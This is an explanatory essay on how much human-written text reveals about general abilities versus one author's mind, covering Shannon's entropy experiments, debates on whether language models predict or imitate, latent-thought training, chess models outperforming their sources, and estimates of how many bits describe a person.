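# What human-written text teaches a model: general ability versus one person's mind

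## What does it mean to recover a mind from text?

A language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of a text. Developers train the largest models on the writing of many millions of people, then usually train them further on set tasks and on human ratings of their answers. These models have abilities that many of those writers shared, such as writing grammatically, doing arithmetic, making legal arguments and drafting business letters. People can also give a model one person's writing and ask it to answer as that person would, but so far models have done this much less well than those general tasks.

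Suppose a schoolteacher who died in 1890 left four hundred letters, none of which mentions votes for women. A current model can write a competent letter of condolence in the English of her day without seeing any of them. If it is given all four hundred and asked what she would have thought of votes for women, it will reply fluently, possibly in something close to her style, but the opinion may still be only what a schoolteacher of 1890 would most likely have held. If her view was unusual, the model could miss it for two reasons. The letters may contain no trace of it, in which case no program can find it, or they may contain a trace that this model fails to use, in which case a better one might. Telling these cases apart requires a measure of how much a text contains about its author, which information theory provides.

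### Prediction and surprise

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. During training, an automatic procedure compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that this token would have received a slightly higher probability. To produce text, the program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats. According to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), most of what developers do after this training is draw out abilities it has already created.

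The score in this game is surprise. If the model gave probability p to the word that turned up, the surprise is −log₂ p bits. One bit is the information you gain by learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true. A word with probability 1/2 therefore carries one bit of surprise, and each halving of the probability adds another, so 1/4 gives two bits and 1/8 gives three. A compression program can use a model's probabilities to store a text. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) explains that the ideal length of the stored file equals the model's total surprise, so a better predictor makes a smaller file.

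Entropy is the surprise to expect on average, before the outcome is in:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Suppose the schoolteacher's letters open with "My dear", and the next word is "friend" half the time, "brother" a quarter of the time, "Anna" an eighth of the time, and "sir" the remaining eighth. The entropy of that word is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing lowers the entropy of another:

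I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty that remains about X once you know Y. If knowing the month of writing reduced the uncertainty about the greeting from 1.75 bits to 1.25, the month and the greeting would share half a bit. This shared information is symmetric, so knowing the greeting would also reduce the uncertainty about the month by half a bit. The symmetry is useful for recovering a person because it means the schoolteacher's letters contain exactly as many bits about her as knowing her would save you in predicting them.

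It also suggests a practical test, which is to measure a model's surprise at one of her letters, first without any other context and then with the other 399 letters in context. If the word "nonsense" carries five bits of surprise the first time and three the second, the other letters supplied two bits. But much of the reduction will come from the names of her pupils and her street, which have little to do with her mind. The person-specific signal is whatever the text contains about its author that knowledge of people in general would not have predicted. It includes her address as well as her opinions, and bits alone do not separate the two.

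### How predictable English is

Claude Shannon made the first serious measurement of how predictable English is in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). If 26 letters and a space are all equally likely, each symbol carries about 4.76 bits. Accounting for how common each letter is lowers this to 4.03, and using the frequencies of pairs and then triples lowers it to 3.32 and 3.1. Shannon had no tables for longer sequences, so he had a person guess the text, because anyone who speaks English implicitly knows an enormous amount about its statistics.

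Shannon had a subject guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, and supplied the right letter after each wrong guess. In one passage, the subject guessed 89 of 129 letters correctly. Errors were most common at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the line of thought could still branch. In another version, the subject kept guessing until right, and Shannon recorded the number of tries. Of 102 symbols, the subject got 79 on the first try and 8 on the second, and needed more than five tries for only 8.

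To convert guesses into bits, Shannon imagined an identical twin of the guesser, who would make exactly the same guesses in the same order. Given only the number of tries each letter took, the twin could rebuild the whole passage. The list of those numbers therefore holds the same information as the text, and since most of its entries are 1, it is easy to put an upper bound on its entropy. If qᵢ is the share of letters found on guess number i, English has at most −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ bits per letter. A second formula, Σ i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i, gives a lower bound. Shannon could prove the lower bound only for a perfect guesser, but rough calculations suggested that it would hold despite human error. With 100 letters of a biography of Jefferson in view, the guesser found the next letter on the first try 80 times in 100, and the bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter.

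The twin is a copy of the reader and need not have anything in common with the author. Any competent reader of English could have supplied about two thirds of the letters in the passage about the dim room. Anything peculiar to the writer was mostly in the other third, along with plain facts of the scene, such as the color of the carpet.

Counting guesses loses some of what the subject knows, because a certain guess and a lucky one both count as one try. Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, had subjects bet on the next symbol instead, at odds of 27 for 1. A subject who stakes an eighth of their money on the right letter multiplies it by 27/8, so the growth of the winnings can be converted into bits of uncertainty per letter. They estimated about 1.3 bits per letter.

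A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which makes it a convenient replacement for the human subject in Shannon's game. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, had four models play the game on web pages and found that with 100 characters of context the results fell inside Shannon's bounds. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, ran a larger model over 925 short stories from Reddit and got 3.7 bits per token, or around one bit per character. They found children's stories easier to predict than the Reddit stories, and modern poetry harder.

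The best recent figures are lower. Tan's group tested 80 models on new text collected in July 2026, which was probably too recent to be in their training data. Google's Gemma-4-31B, with 31 billion adjustable numbers, needed about 0.73 bits per character for English fiction, 0.60 for news and 0.56 for encyclopedia articles. A model about a fortieth of the size needed 1.0 for the same fiction. These figures aren't quite comparable with Shannon's range. The models also had to predict capitals and punctuation, which is harder, but they could use thousands of preceding characters instead of 100.

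All the model figures are also upper bounds on the text's true entropy. A model's average surprise is that entropy plus a penalty for every probability it gets wrong, and nobody knows how much of the total is penalty. OpenAI acknowledges this about the data on which it tracks its own models. If surprise stopped falling as models received more context, that would suggest a floor. Scheibner and colleagues found it still falling at about 10,000 characters for web text, though it seemed to level off for poetry. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy, 2026) also found no plateau in the openings of 500 books and 500 long scientific documents, typically about half a million characters each.

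The first chapter of a book can still help predict a sentence in the twentieth. The distant words may bear directly on the later ones, as when a character comes back. Another possibility, which Scheibner's group also considers, is that the whole text shares some hidden quantity, which a longer sample lets a reader estimate more exactly. The author is an obvious candidate for part of that quantity, along with the topic and the genre. Lufkin and colleagues estimate that a stretch of about 65,000 characters of a book carries at least 1,280 bits of information about the next stretch of the same length, which would take over 40,000 bits to store outright at the rate for fiction. Doubling both stretches raises the shared information by only a half or slightly more. The author's habits can account for only part of this shared information.

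So the part of a text that depends on who wrote it is probably small next to the part any English writer would have produced, and a good average score is weak evidence that a model has captured it. Even a hundredth of a bit per character adds up to 5,000 bits over a book of 500,000 characters, which is enough to hold a great deal about one person. Modest changes in the average can matter for general ability too. On OpenAI's measure, which tests models on the company's own code, the model behind the first ChatGPT scored 0.99, and the one that began producing groundbreaking mathematics scored about 0.76.

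### Five things "recovering a person" can mean

People who disagree about whether text can bring back a person are often not talking about the same achievement. There are at least five, and in rough order of difficulty they are:

1. Recognising the author, for instance by picking out the schoolteacher as the writer of an unsigned letter.
2. Describing her traits: she was about fifty, devout and inclined to worry.
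3. Predicting her answers to questions that the letters don't settle outright.
4. Following her reasoning, so that one gets to her answer by way of the considerations she would have weighed, and can say what would have changed her mind.
5. Re-creating her, as something that has her memories and outlook and would go on from there as she would have.

"Mind" in all of these means beliefs, values, memories and habits of reasoning. Researchers can test a re-creation for these without settling whether it would also be conscious.

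Success at one of them does not imply success at the next. Recognizing a writer takes little information. Picking one out of 1,024 equally likely candidates takes 10 bits, which a fondness for dashes and a couple of odd spellings might provide, but those habits don't show what the writer thought about votes for women.

A description of someone's traits gets closer to their mind, but it fits many people. Two devout, worried schoolteachers of fifty could still have disagreed about who should be allowed to vote. Gwern's essay *How Complex Are Individual Differences?* cites work in which a small sample of someone's Facebook posts predicted 13% of the variation in measured IQ and 9 to 17% of the variation in the five standard dimensions of personality. Such predictions provide real information about a person but leave most of the variation unexplained.

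A high score at predicting a person's views counts as recovery only to the extent that it beats the prior, meaning what one would assume about her from knowledge of people in general. If nine in ten of her contemporaries opposed votes for women, a program that always replies "opposed" will be right about nine in ten people like her without reading any of their letters. Recovery also depends on how stable the person's answers are. Gwern describes writing a long reply to an old email and then finding an earlier reply that was almost the same, down to the wording. But people's answers also vary from day to day for no traceable reason. Gwern argues that such random variation can't be a meaningful part of who someone is, so a reconstruction need not reproduce it. That seems right for a slip on a questionnaire, but it is less clear for a person whose main traits, according to friends, include changeability.

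A model that predicted every recorded answer correctly might still be wrong about the reasons. For example, one woman might oppose a suffrage bill because of scripture, and another because she distrusts the party behind it. They would give the same answers until a different party took up the bill. A woman's letters would have to show her arguing, or changing her mind, before anyone could tell which reason was hers.

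Re-creation requires all of this together with her memories, including many she never wrote down. Gwern calls rebuilding someone entirely from surviving records, with no brain scan, "beta uploading". It might be less hopeless than it sounds if most of any person's mind is common to everyone, since the records would then have to supply only the differences. Philosophers would still disagree about whether the result was her.

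The order is only rough, and the harder achievements do not always include the easier ones. A sister who had lived with the schoolteacher for thirty years could probably have given the schoolteacher's opinion on nearly anything, but might still have failed to pick her unsigned writing out of a pile.

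## How can a model learn human abilities without recovering any author's mind?

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued that predicting text is harder than writing it. He was answering people who thought that a program trained on human writing could at best become as clever as the humans who wrote it. Suppose a web page lists large numbers, each followed by the two primes that multiply to give it. Whoever made the page only had to pick the primes and multiply them. A program reading from left to right meets the product first and would have to factor it to predict the primes, which is far harder. Similarly, a scientist writes up a result by copying it from a notebook, while a predictor has to guess how the experiment came out. People also make mistakes without any effort, but predicting someone's mistake takes some knowledge of that person.

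Yudkowsky drew on a description by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, of text as the shadow of whatever process produced it. On this view, GPT-4 is trained to model "the thoughts in your mind whose shadow is your text output". Yudkowsky did not think GPT-4 could do this well, but he argued that a program could always improve its training score by knowing more about what the writer was thinking, because it would then guess the next word better. His most extreme example was a mind that could guess the next nonsense word you were about to make up. Another researcher, Jan Kulveit, thought that example belonged in philosophical thought experiments.

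Connor Blake, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked how anyone could know that the shadow holds enough information to reconstruct the thoughts. Blake compared the problem to a CT scan, in which a computer works out the inside of a body from X-rays. A scan can show a tumor but lacks the resolution to show which gene mutated, and a better computer wouldn't help because the X-rays don't carry that information. Blake also doubted that a model could produce new ideas in mathematics or physics if it had learned only from people who make mistakes and don't fully understand the world.

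The replies mostly addressed this second doubt. One person admitted they had no conclusive argument, but pointed out that earlier skeptics had been wrong about how much imitation could achieve, and that developers could train a model further on tasks after it had learned from text. Another argued that a program needs fewer artificial neurons to learn how to reason from a few premises than to memorize every sentence such reasoning might produce. A third noted that the available text covers more subjects than any one person knows.

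Events have since settled the second doubt for current AI systems, which receive much training beyond human text. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that the proof was found with Claude, the company's model. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain a language for computer-checked proofs, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Nobody had written this proof down before, so Claude can't have copied it. But the result doesn't answer Blake's first doubt, because a model could prove the theorem without having worked out what any particular mathematician was thinking. Blake may have been right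 about the shadow but drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

In a reply to Yudkowsky, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a human would say or *by way of* predicting it. In the first case, the model works out an answer in its own way, then uses it to predict the human's words. In the second, it predicts a human's reasoning one step at a time, and the steps lead it to a correct conclusion for the same reason they lead a human there. Christiano suggested asking a model to predict the outcome of a news story directly, and then asking it to predict a person thinking the story through. If the second method gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from steps it has copied. He expected each method to be better in some ways, since models also pick up much unspoken knowledge about news stories that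 people lack.

A model can copy the steps in a text without recovering the mind of the person who wrote them. The schoolteacher's pupils could learn long division from her without learning anything about her faith, because long division works no matter who does it.

Christiano also thought that the difficulty of perfect prediction shows little about a program that is far from perfect. He imagined a game of rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but in code. Perfect play requires breaking the code, but a program that wins a third of its games may have learned nothing about codes. Similarly, a perfect predictor of the schoolteacher's letters might need a full model of her mind, but a fairly good one might need only English, the conventions of letter-writing and some facts about her village. Yudkowsky later agreed with a narrower reading of his post, in which the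 training task keeps rewarding improvement after a program reaches human ability. That claim has held up well, but we can't infer from it what a model learns on the way.

### What everyone repeats and what only one person writes

A doctor can learn little about a patient from one blurred scan. Combining a million blurred scans of different patients would show very precisely where the human liver usually sits, but would still not reveal any patient's mutation. Text from many authors similarly reveals much more about people in general than about any one author, and a small statistical model shows how large that difference can be.

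Suppose each letter a person writes gives a noisy reading of some attitude, such as how strongly they favor votes for women:

y = μ + aᵢ + e

Here μ is the average attitude of all writers, aᵢ is how far writer i is from that average, and e is everything else that affected this letter, such as the writer's mood or a wish to please the recipient. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose there are a million writers with nine letters each, and that aᵢ has a variance of 1 and e a variance of 9, so most of the variation between letters is noise.

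Averaging one writer's nine letters cuts the variance of the noise from 9 to 1. Adding the variance of 1 that comes from real differences between writers gives 2. Averaging over a million writers then divides this by a million:

Var(estimate of μ) = (1 + 9/9) / 1,000,000 = 0.000002

The typical error is the square root of this, or about 0.0014, on a scale where people typically differ from the average by 1.

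For an individual writer, only that person's nine letters help. Their average is half signal and half noise, since each has a variance of 1. If both follow bell curves, the best guess lies halfway between the writer's own average and everyone's, and the variance that remains is

1 × (9/9) / (1 + 9/9) = 1/2

Half of what makes this writer different is still unexplained, so the nine letters have supplied half a bit of information about the writer's attitude. With ten million writers instead of one million, the estimate of μ would have a tenth of the variance, but the uncertainty about each person would be the same. Only more letters from the same person would reduce that uncertainty, and they would do so slowly. After n letters the unexplained share is 9/(9 + n), so it takes 81 letters to reach a tenth and 891 to reach a hundredth.

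Letters from many people help a little in estimating what one person is like, because they show how much people differ and how noisy letters are. Both numbers are needed to work out that the right guess is halfway.

Some of what this model leaves out would help a program trying to recover one person. A person's attitudes are often related, so the schoolteacher's remarks about temperance or the church are evidence about her view of votes for women, and a program can learn these connections from other people's writing. One blunt sentence may also be better evidence than nine vague letters. Other factors the model leaves out make the task harder. Nine letters from the same unhappy winter share a mood, so they contain less information than nine letters from different years. People also choose what to write about, and the schoolteacher left no letters about votes for women, so any estimate of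 her view has to rely on her remarks about other subjects.

Nearly every writer makes verbs agree with their subjects in nearly every sentence, while one schoolteacher's private joke about the vicar appears only in her letters. A model with limited room therefore improves its score more by learning agreement than by storing the joke, though it doesn't learn grammar by averaging everyone's sentences. It also gains from a general skill of picking up a writer's habits from the page so far, since that skill helps on every page. This is probably why a model can adapt to one person's writing when someone supplies it. Training mostly teaches the model how to adapt, and it still needs enough of the person's text to adapt to.

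### Different thoughts behind the same page

If a ledger contains 17 × 24 = 408, the clerk may have added 17 × 20 and 17 × 4, added 24 × 10 and 24 × 7, or looked up the answer in a table. A program that predicts "408" gets the same score whichever method it uses, even one that no clerk would try.

This can be put more generally. Let X be a text and Z the thoughts behind it. The probability a model gives to the text is a sum over every train of thought that could have produced it:

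p(X) = Σ p(Z) p(X | Z)

Ordinary training adjusts only the left side, because nobody recorded Z. Many different accounts of what people think and how thoughts turn into words add up to the same probability for the words. Some may be quite unlike what went on in the writer's head.

Models and people predict single words differently. According to *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025), models have become too good at guessing the next word to stand in for human readers, whose guesses are spread over more possibilities. The paper suggests training models on amounts of text closer to what a person encounters, and flattening their probabilities, which earlier work had found to improve the match. But it also warns that even with ideal training data, the mismatch will remain if models generalize from it differently than people do. Although these findings concern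 readers, they are a reason not to assume that a model predicts people's words in a human way just because it predicts them well.

Since 2025, several groups have tried to supply the missing thoughts. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (Ruan, Band and colleagues, 2025) starts from an idea close to Yudkowsky's, that web text is the compressed result of much longer thinking. A person who reads a research paper fills in the missing steps, and Ruan's group wanted a model to learn the same way. They cut mathematical web pages into chunks of around eight sentences and asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to write out the background knowledge and reasoning that might lie behind each chunk. They then trained a model with 1.1 billion adjustable numbers on the chunks and thoughts together. They placed each thought at random either before its chunk, so that the model practiced using it, or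 after, so that the model practiced inferring it.

They compared this with other ways of using the same amount of training, about 8 billion tokens. Only the run on fresh text used more than 480 million tokens of original web pages. MATH contains competition problems, and GSM8K contains word problems for schoolchildren.

| Training material | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Original text, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
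| Fresh original text, no repetition | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| Text rewritten to include reasoning | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| Original text plus inferred thoughts | 25.4% | 33.6% |

So the inferred thoughts helped more than having nearly 17 times as much human text.

Next, Ruan's group had the small model write the thoughts itself, after a start on examples from GPT-4o-mini. For each chunk it drafted four candidate thoughts, and the procedure drew one of them at random in proportion to a weight:

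w = p(Z, X) / q(Z | X)

The weight's numerator is the probability the model gives to the thought and the text together. The denominator is the probability that the model produces that thought after seeing the text, so dividing by it corrects for thoughts the model produces too readily. A thought gets a higher weight if it is simple and makes the text easy to predict. The group retrained the model on the chosen thoughts and repeated the process, and MATH scores rose for three rounds. GSM8K scores fell over the rounds when the model was given a few examples, but they stayed above those of models trained on raw text. The experiments used one small model and mostly mathematical pages.

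These results support part of Yudkowsky's case, because modeling something behind the text clearly helped. But the procedure never compares an inferred thought with what the author was actually thinking. In one example, the inferred thought behind a clumsily worded tutorial on a statistical technique is a tidy explanation of covariance matrices and eigenvectors. The tutorial's author may have had all that in mind, or may have been paraphrasing a textbook without quite following it. The weighting formula can't distinguish these cases, because it only measures how likely each explanation makes the words.

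Later versions of the idea have the same gap. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) adds a generated train of thought to the end of each document, and reports that models then learn more from the same data. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) has a model insert thoughts at suitable places in the text. In both, a model generates the thoughts from the finished text. They may be better than the author's own thoughts, which is fine for teaching mathematics. But to test whether a model reasons like a particular person, one would need to compare its reasons with that person's.

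### Better than any of the sources

A model can also outperform everyone it learned from if they make different mistakes. In a chess position, 40% of weak players might find the right move, while 5% make each of twelve different blunders. A program that matches how often these players choose each move will find the right one 40% of the time, but a program that always plays the most likely move will find it every time.

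Developers control this with a setting called temperature. The usual rule raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. At τ = 1, the probabilities stay the same. At τ = 0.5, the right move in this example goes from 40% to 84%, and as τ approaches zero the program almost always picks it, which is in effect a vote among the players.

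Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested this on about a billion games from the chess website Lichess. They trained models to predict the next character in the record of a game, without giving them the rules or showing them the board. Separate models learned from games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. At a temperature close to zero, the 1000 and 1300 models both played at roughly 1500, well above anyone in their data, but the 1500 model did not outperform the players in its data.

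Zhang's group had proved that temperature matters here. If all the sources face the same positions and contribute equally, a perfect imitator's average score equals the average of theirs, so it can't beat the best of them, but a vote can. The vote helps most in a few critical positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. The group's explanation for the 1500 model is that stronger players' moves vary less, so a vote has fewer scattered errors to remove. Measurements of how much players' moves differed in common positions fit this explanation. The group stressed that cancelling errors is not evidence of new abstract reasoning.

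The resulting 1500-rated program doesn't play like anyone in the data. Picking the most likely move improves its chess by removing the blunders peculiar to each player. It also makes the program a worse model of any one player, because those blunders are part of what you would need to recognize that player or predict their next game.

Some of the same researchers later studied other ways a model can outperform its sources. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a world of fictional people and places, so that no model could have read about it. They simulated experts who each knew some of the facts, had them write paragraphs, and trained a model on those paragraphs. With 100 experts who each got only 20% of the facts right, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero, but close to 20% at temperature 1. For any given fact, about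 twenty experts agreed on the truth while the rest made different mistakes.

Voting fails when most people share a misconception, as they often do outside their own subject. A model can still do well if the people who know a subject write most of the text about it. For two experts a and b, Abreu's group showed that the model can beat both of them only if

E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0

Here r is how well each expert does on a question, g is the probability that text on that question came from each of them, and E is the average over all questions. So the expert who knows more about a question must also tend to write more about it. With enough specialists who mostly wrote about what they knew, the model became almost perfect, even when each specialist knew only 10% or 1% of the facts. This may be closer to how models learned law and medicine, since lawyers, for example, write most of the text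 on contracts.

Abreu's group also tested questions that no single expert could answer. For example, one expert might know which province a town is in and another might know who governs that province, but neither could name the governor from the town alone. After training on 80,000 two-step facts that each lay within one expert's field, a model answered 34% of the questions that crossed fields, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut based on which answers were common. Varying the wording of the single facts raised this to 37%. Letting the model write out the intermediate step, such as the province's name, raised it above 60%, because the model then only needed to recall facts that some expert had stated. Combining knowledge in this way goes beyond voting and seems a more promising explanation for new results in mathematics, though linking facts about a made-up world is very different from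 proving a theorem.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, found a more modest effect in models trained on both correct and incorrect solutions to the same mathematical problems. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million adjustable numbers assigned 59% of the probability to the correct solution, compared with the 50% expected from matching the frequencies in the data. Smaller models showed no such preference on the main set of problems. In larger models, replacing the random errors with a learnable false rule moved the correct share from 5 points above the neutral level to 7 points below it. Training therefore preserves a mistake that many people make in the same way, and may even make it more likely than it was in the data. If nearly everyone in 1890 gave the same bad argument against votes for women, a model trained on their writing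 would learn that argument well.

Errors can also cancel when there is only one teacher. In *weak-to-strong generalization*, a stronger model learns from a single weaker model's answers and ends up better than its teacher. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, analyzed simple two-layer networks and found conditions under which the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's. If the teacher's error falls by a factor of ten, the student's falls by a factor of a hundred. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, studied another kind of small network. They found that, with plenty of data, the student corrects the teacher's wrong labels early in training, but training for too long can make it worse again. Presumably it starts to fit the teacher's mistakes, so someone who wanted to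 copy the teacher, mistakes included, would keep training.

### What training beyond text adds

None of this shows that text alone taught Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, an automatic checker or a person scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. In mathematics, a checker can confirm a final answer or every step of a proof. Each score gives the model information that may not have been in any human text. In games, such training can work without any human examples. The chess program AlphaZero became far stronger than any human by playing against itself.

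Ruan's group describe systems such as OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese model R1 as learning to reason with the help of verified answers, starting from a base model already made strong by training on text. OpenAI holds that later training mostly draws out abilities the model gained by learning to predict text. Even if so, later training could still play a large role, because an ability that a model shows once in ten thousand attempts is of little use until it becomes reliable. A 2024 review of Yudkowsky's post on the forum LessWrong called the question of what a model could do from human text alone "academic", because developers were already using so many other kinds of training.

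The question still matters for deciding how much text contains about people. Models' present capabilities come from a combination of text, checkers, human ratings and material written by other models, so they don't show how much models learned from text alone. The small experiments isolate the effect of text better, because Zhang's chess models learned only by predicting games and Krestnikov's only by predicting solutions. Ruan and colleagues' best result isolates it less well. GPT-4o-mini had gone through further training before it wrote the thoughts, and some of what it learned there must have passed to the smaller model. The rounds in which the small model wrote its own thoughts reduce this problem, but they also began with examples from GPT-4o-mini.

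Later training probably also widens the gap between general ability and knowledge of one person. A program can check a million attempted proofs overnight, but no program can check a guess about what the schoolteacher would have thought about votes for women. If she were alive, she could grade the model's attempts herself, but far fewer of them. Ratings from many people are no substitute for hers, because they reward answers that most raters like, which may be quite different from the answers she would have given.

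## How many bits describe one person, and how many does a person write?

If the schoolteacher's letters held fewer bits than it takes to describe her, no program could rebuild her from them alone. We can estimate the bits in the letters by counting words, but it is harder to estimate how many bits describe a person. Estimates run from about a million bits to 64,000 trillion, mainly because they count different things. Some count connections in the brain, some count what people can remember, and the smallest tries to count only what makes someone the person they are.

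### Counting connections

An emulation is a computer program that runs a copy of a particular brain. In their *Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom listed how much storage one would need at different levels of detail, in a table that Gwern reproduces in *How Complex Are Individual Differences?* A map of 100,000 brain regions and their connections would fit in 30 megabytes, while a record of every molecule would fill about 300 trillion terabytes. Gwern thinks the likeliest level is that of single neurons sending each other electrical pulses, called spikes. With 10¹⁵ connections at 8 bytes each, and 8 bits in a byte, this kind of emulation would need

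10¹⁵ × 8 bytes = 8,000 terabytes = 6.4 × 10¹⁶ bits

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) counts only the strength of each connection. It assumes 10¹⁴ synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another, and 5 bits for the strength of each, for a total of 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, or around 50 terabytes. Zheng and Meister consider even this a vast overestimate, because it treats every possible pattern of connections as a working brain.

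Such counts also assume that synapses store memories, which some biologists doubt. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* (Cook, 2026) reviews the evidence against this assumption. In the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, most of the tiny spines that carry synapses last only about two weeks, but memories can last a lifetime. Fruit fly larvae that have learned to avoid a smell still avoid it as adults, although the relevant synapses break down during metamorphosis. Cook's proposal that the machinery for reading genes also stores memories is speculative. But if memories are stored outside synapses, counting synapses won't show how much anyone remembers.

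Zheng and Meister get a tighter limit by estimating how much information can enter a brain. The human genome has about 3 billion bases. Each is one of four chemical letters, which takes 2 bits to specify, so the genome holds about 6 billion bits. The rest has to come through the senses, and they estimate that people can take in and remember only about 10 bits per second. A century without sleep would add about 30 billion bits at that rate. Genome and experience together would fit in 5 gigabytes, about a ten-thousandth of what they think the synapses could store.

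The figure of 10 bits per second comes from measuring how fast people do things. An advanced typist types 120 words a minute, or ten keystrokes a second, which is 10 bits per second at one bit per character. Hitting a key slightly harder doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text. A memory champion who studied a shuffled deck of cards for 12.74 seconds took in 226 bits, or 18 per second, and one who memorized 1,467 binary digits in five minutes took in about 5 per second. The figure is rough, since Zheng and Meister also list 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognizing objects. But even at 50 bits per second, a century of learning would come to only 20 gigabytes.

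Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. For conscious tasks and memories, Sauerbrei found the argument "pretty airtight". Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, argues that all the measurements come from people acting through their bodies, so they can't rule out a faster internal stream of plans and meanings. The size of any such stream is still unknown. Zheng and Meister think the feeling of having a much richer inner life than one can express is an illusion.

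Jiang's doubt matters more than Sauerbrei's for recovering someone from text, because nobody expects the schoolteacher's letters to show how she kept her balance. If she thought far more than she could have put into words, the letters hold a smaller share of her mind than the figure of 10 bits per second suggests.

I am less sure about the 5-gigabyte limit, because it assumes that experience shapes the brain only through what people consciously notice and could recall. Zheng and Meister defend this assumption with an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens' visual cortex reorganized, but even a perfect adaptation would encode only that edges fall within a range of 40 degrees instead of 180, which is log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. This simple case shows little about how a child picks up an accent or a fear of her father. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton,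 whom Gwern quotes, uses similar numbers to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. A person has about 10¹⁴ synapses but lives for only about 10⁹ seconds, so Hinton thinks the brain must learn from raw perception, which can provide 100,000 dimensions of constraint every second. If Hinton is right, far more than 10 bits per second shapes the brain. The limit also leaves out chance, since random events during growth make even identical twins' brains differ.

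### What people remember

The psychologist Thomas Landauer tried to measure what people retain, rather than working from the brain's hardware. *How Much Do People Remember?* (Landauer, 1986) drew on experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, then took a test minutes or days later. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) explains that the tests often used true-or-false or multiple-choice questions, so that even a vague memory would show. The experiments often included a second group who had never seen the material, because a clever person can guess some answers. The difference between the groups' scores shows how much the first group remembered, and dividing that amount by study time gives the rate at which they committed it to memory.

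Landauer's readers covered 180 words a minute, or three per second, and remembered about 0.4 bits per word, which is 1.2 bits per second. At one bit per character, an English word with its space carries about 6 bits, so they remembered roughly a fifteenth of the information in what they read.

Landauer imagined that the brain files each picture under a random code, long enough that a new picture rarely matches an old one by accident. Telling 10,000 pictures apart takes at least log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3, bits per picture. According to Mollica and Piantadosi, in *Humans store ∼ 1.5 megabytes during language acquisition*, Landauer estimated between 10 and 14 bits per item, and later experiments gave similar results. Landauer's rate for pictures was 2.3 bits per second.

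Over the waking hours of 70 years, these rates add up to 1.8 billion bits for reading and 3.4 billion for pictures. Landauer also allowed for forgetting. Suppose people gain 2 bits per second and lose a billionth of what they know every second. Their store stops growing when the two balance:

2 = 10⁻⁹ × B, so B = 2 billion bits

By this method, someone would have about 1.4 billion bits after 70 years. A separate estimate from word knowledge came to half a billion. All four results are close to a billion bits, or 125 megabytes.

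Merkle thinks this estimate is accurate only to within a factor of ten, and notes that it leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle. It also extrapolates from experiments that lasted days at most to a whole lifetime. But it has a firmer basis than counting synapses, because it starts from things people demonstrably remembered.

Much of what people remember is common knowledge, so what makes one person different from another takes up less than the full billion bits. Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that knowing English takes about 12.5 million bits. Nearly all of these store the meanings of words (40,000 words × 300 dimensions of meaning × 1 bit). The sounds of the words take 400,000 bits and the grammar only about 700. These are rough guesses, and the total could be anywhere from 0.8 to 41 million bits. Any two English speakers share most of this knowledge, and they also share facts like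 the order of the months and what happens at a wedding. Landauer's method can't separate shared knowledge from private memories, because the experimenters chose the material.

### A million bits for what matters

In *Project Hyperion Part I*, the blogger philosophybear asks whether some future technology could bring back the poet John Keats from his writing. Philosophybear counts only the bits that bear on whether someone is really you and that can't be predicted from knowledge of people in general. These include memories you sometimes muse over, but not anything that changes from day to day. Philosophybear guesses that there are about a million such bits, and that limited forms of survival would need far fewer, but mentions rough calculations behind the million figure without giving them.

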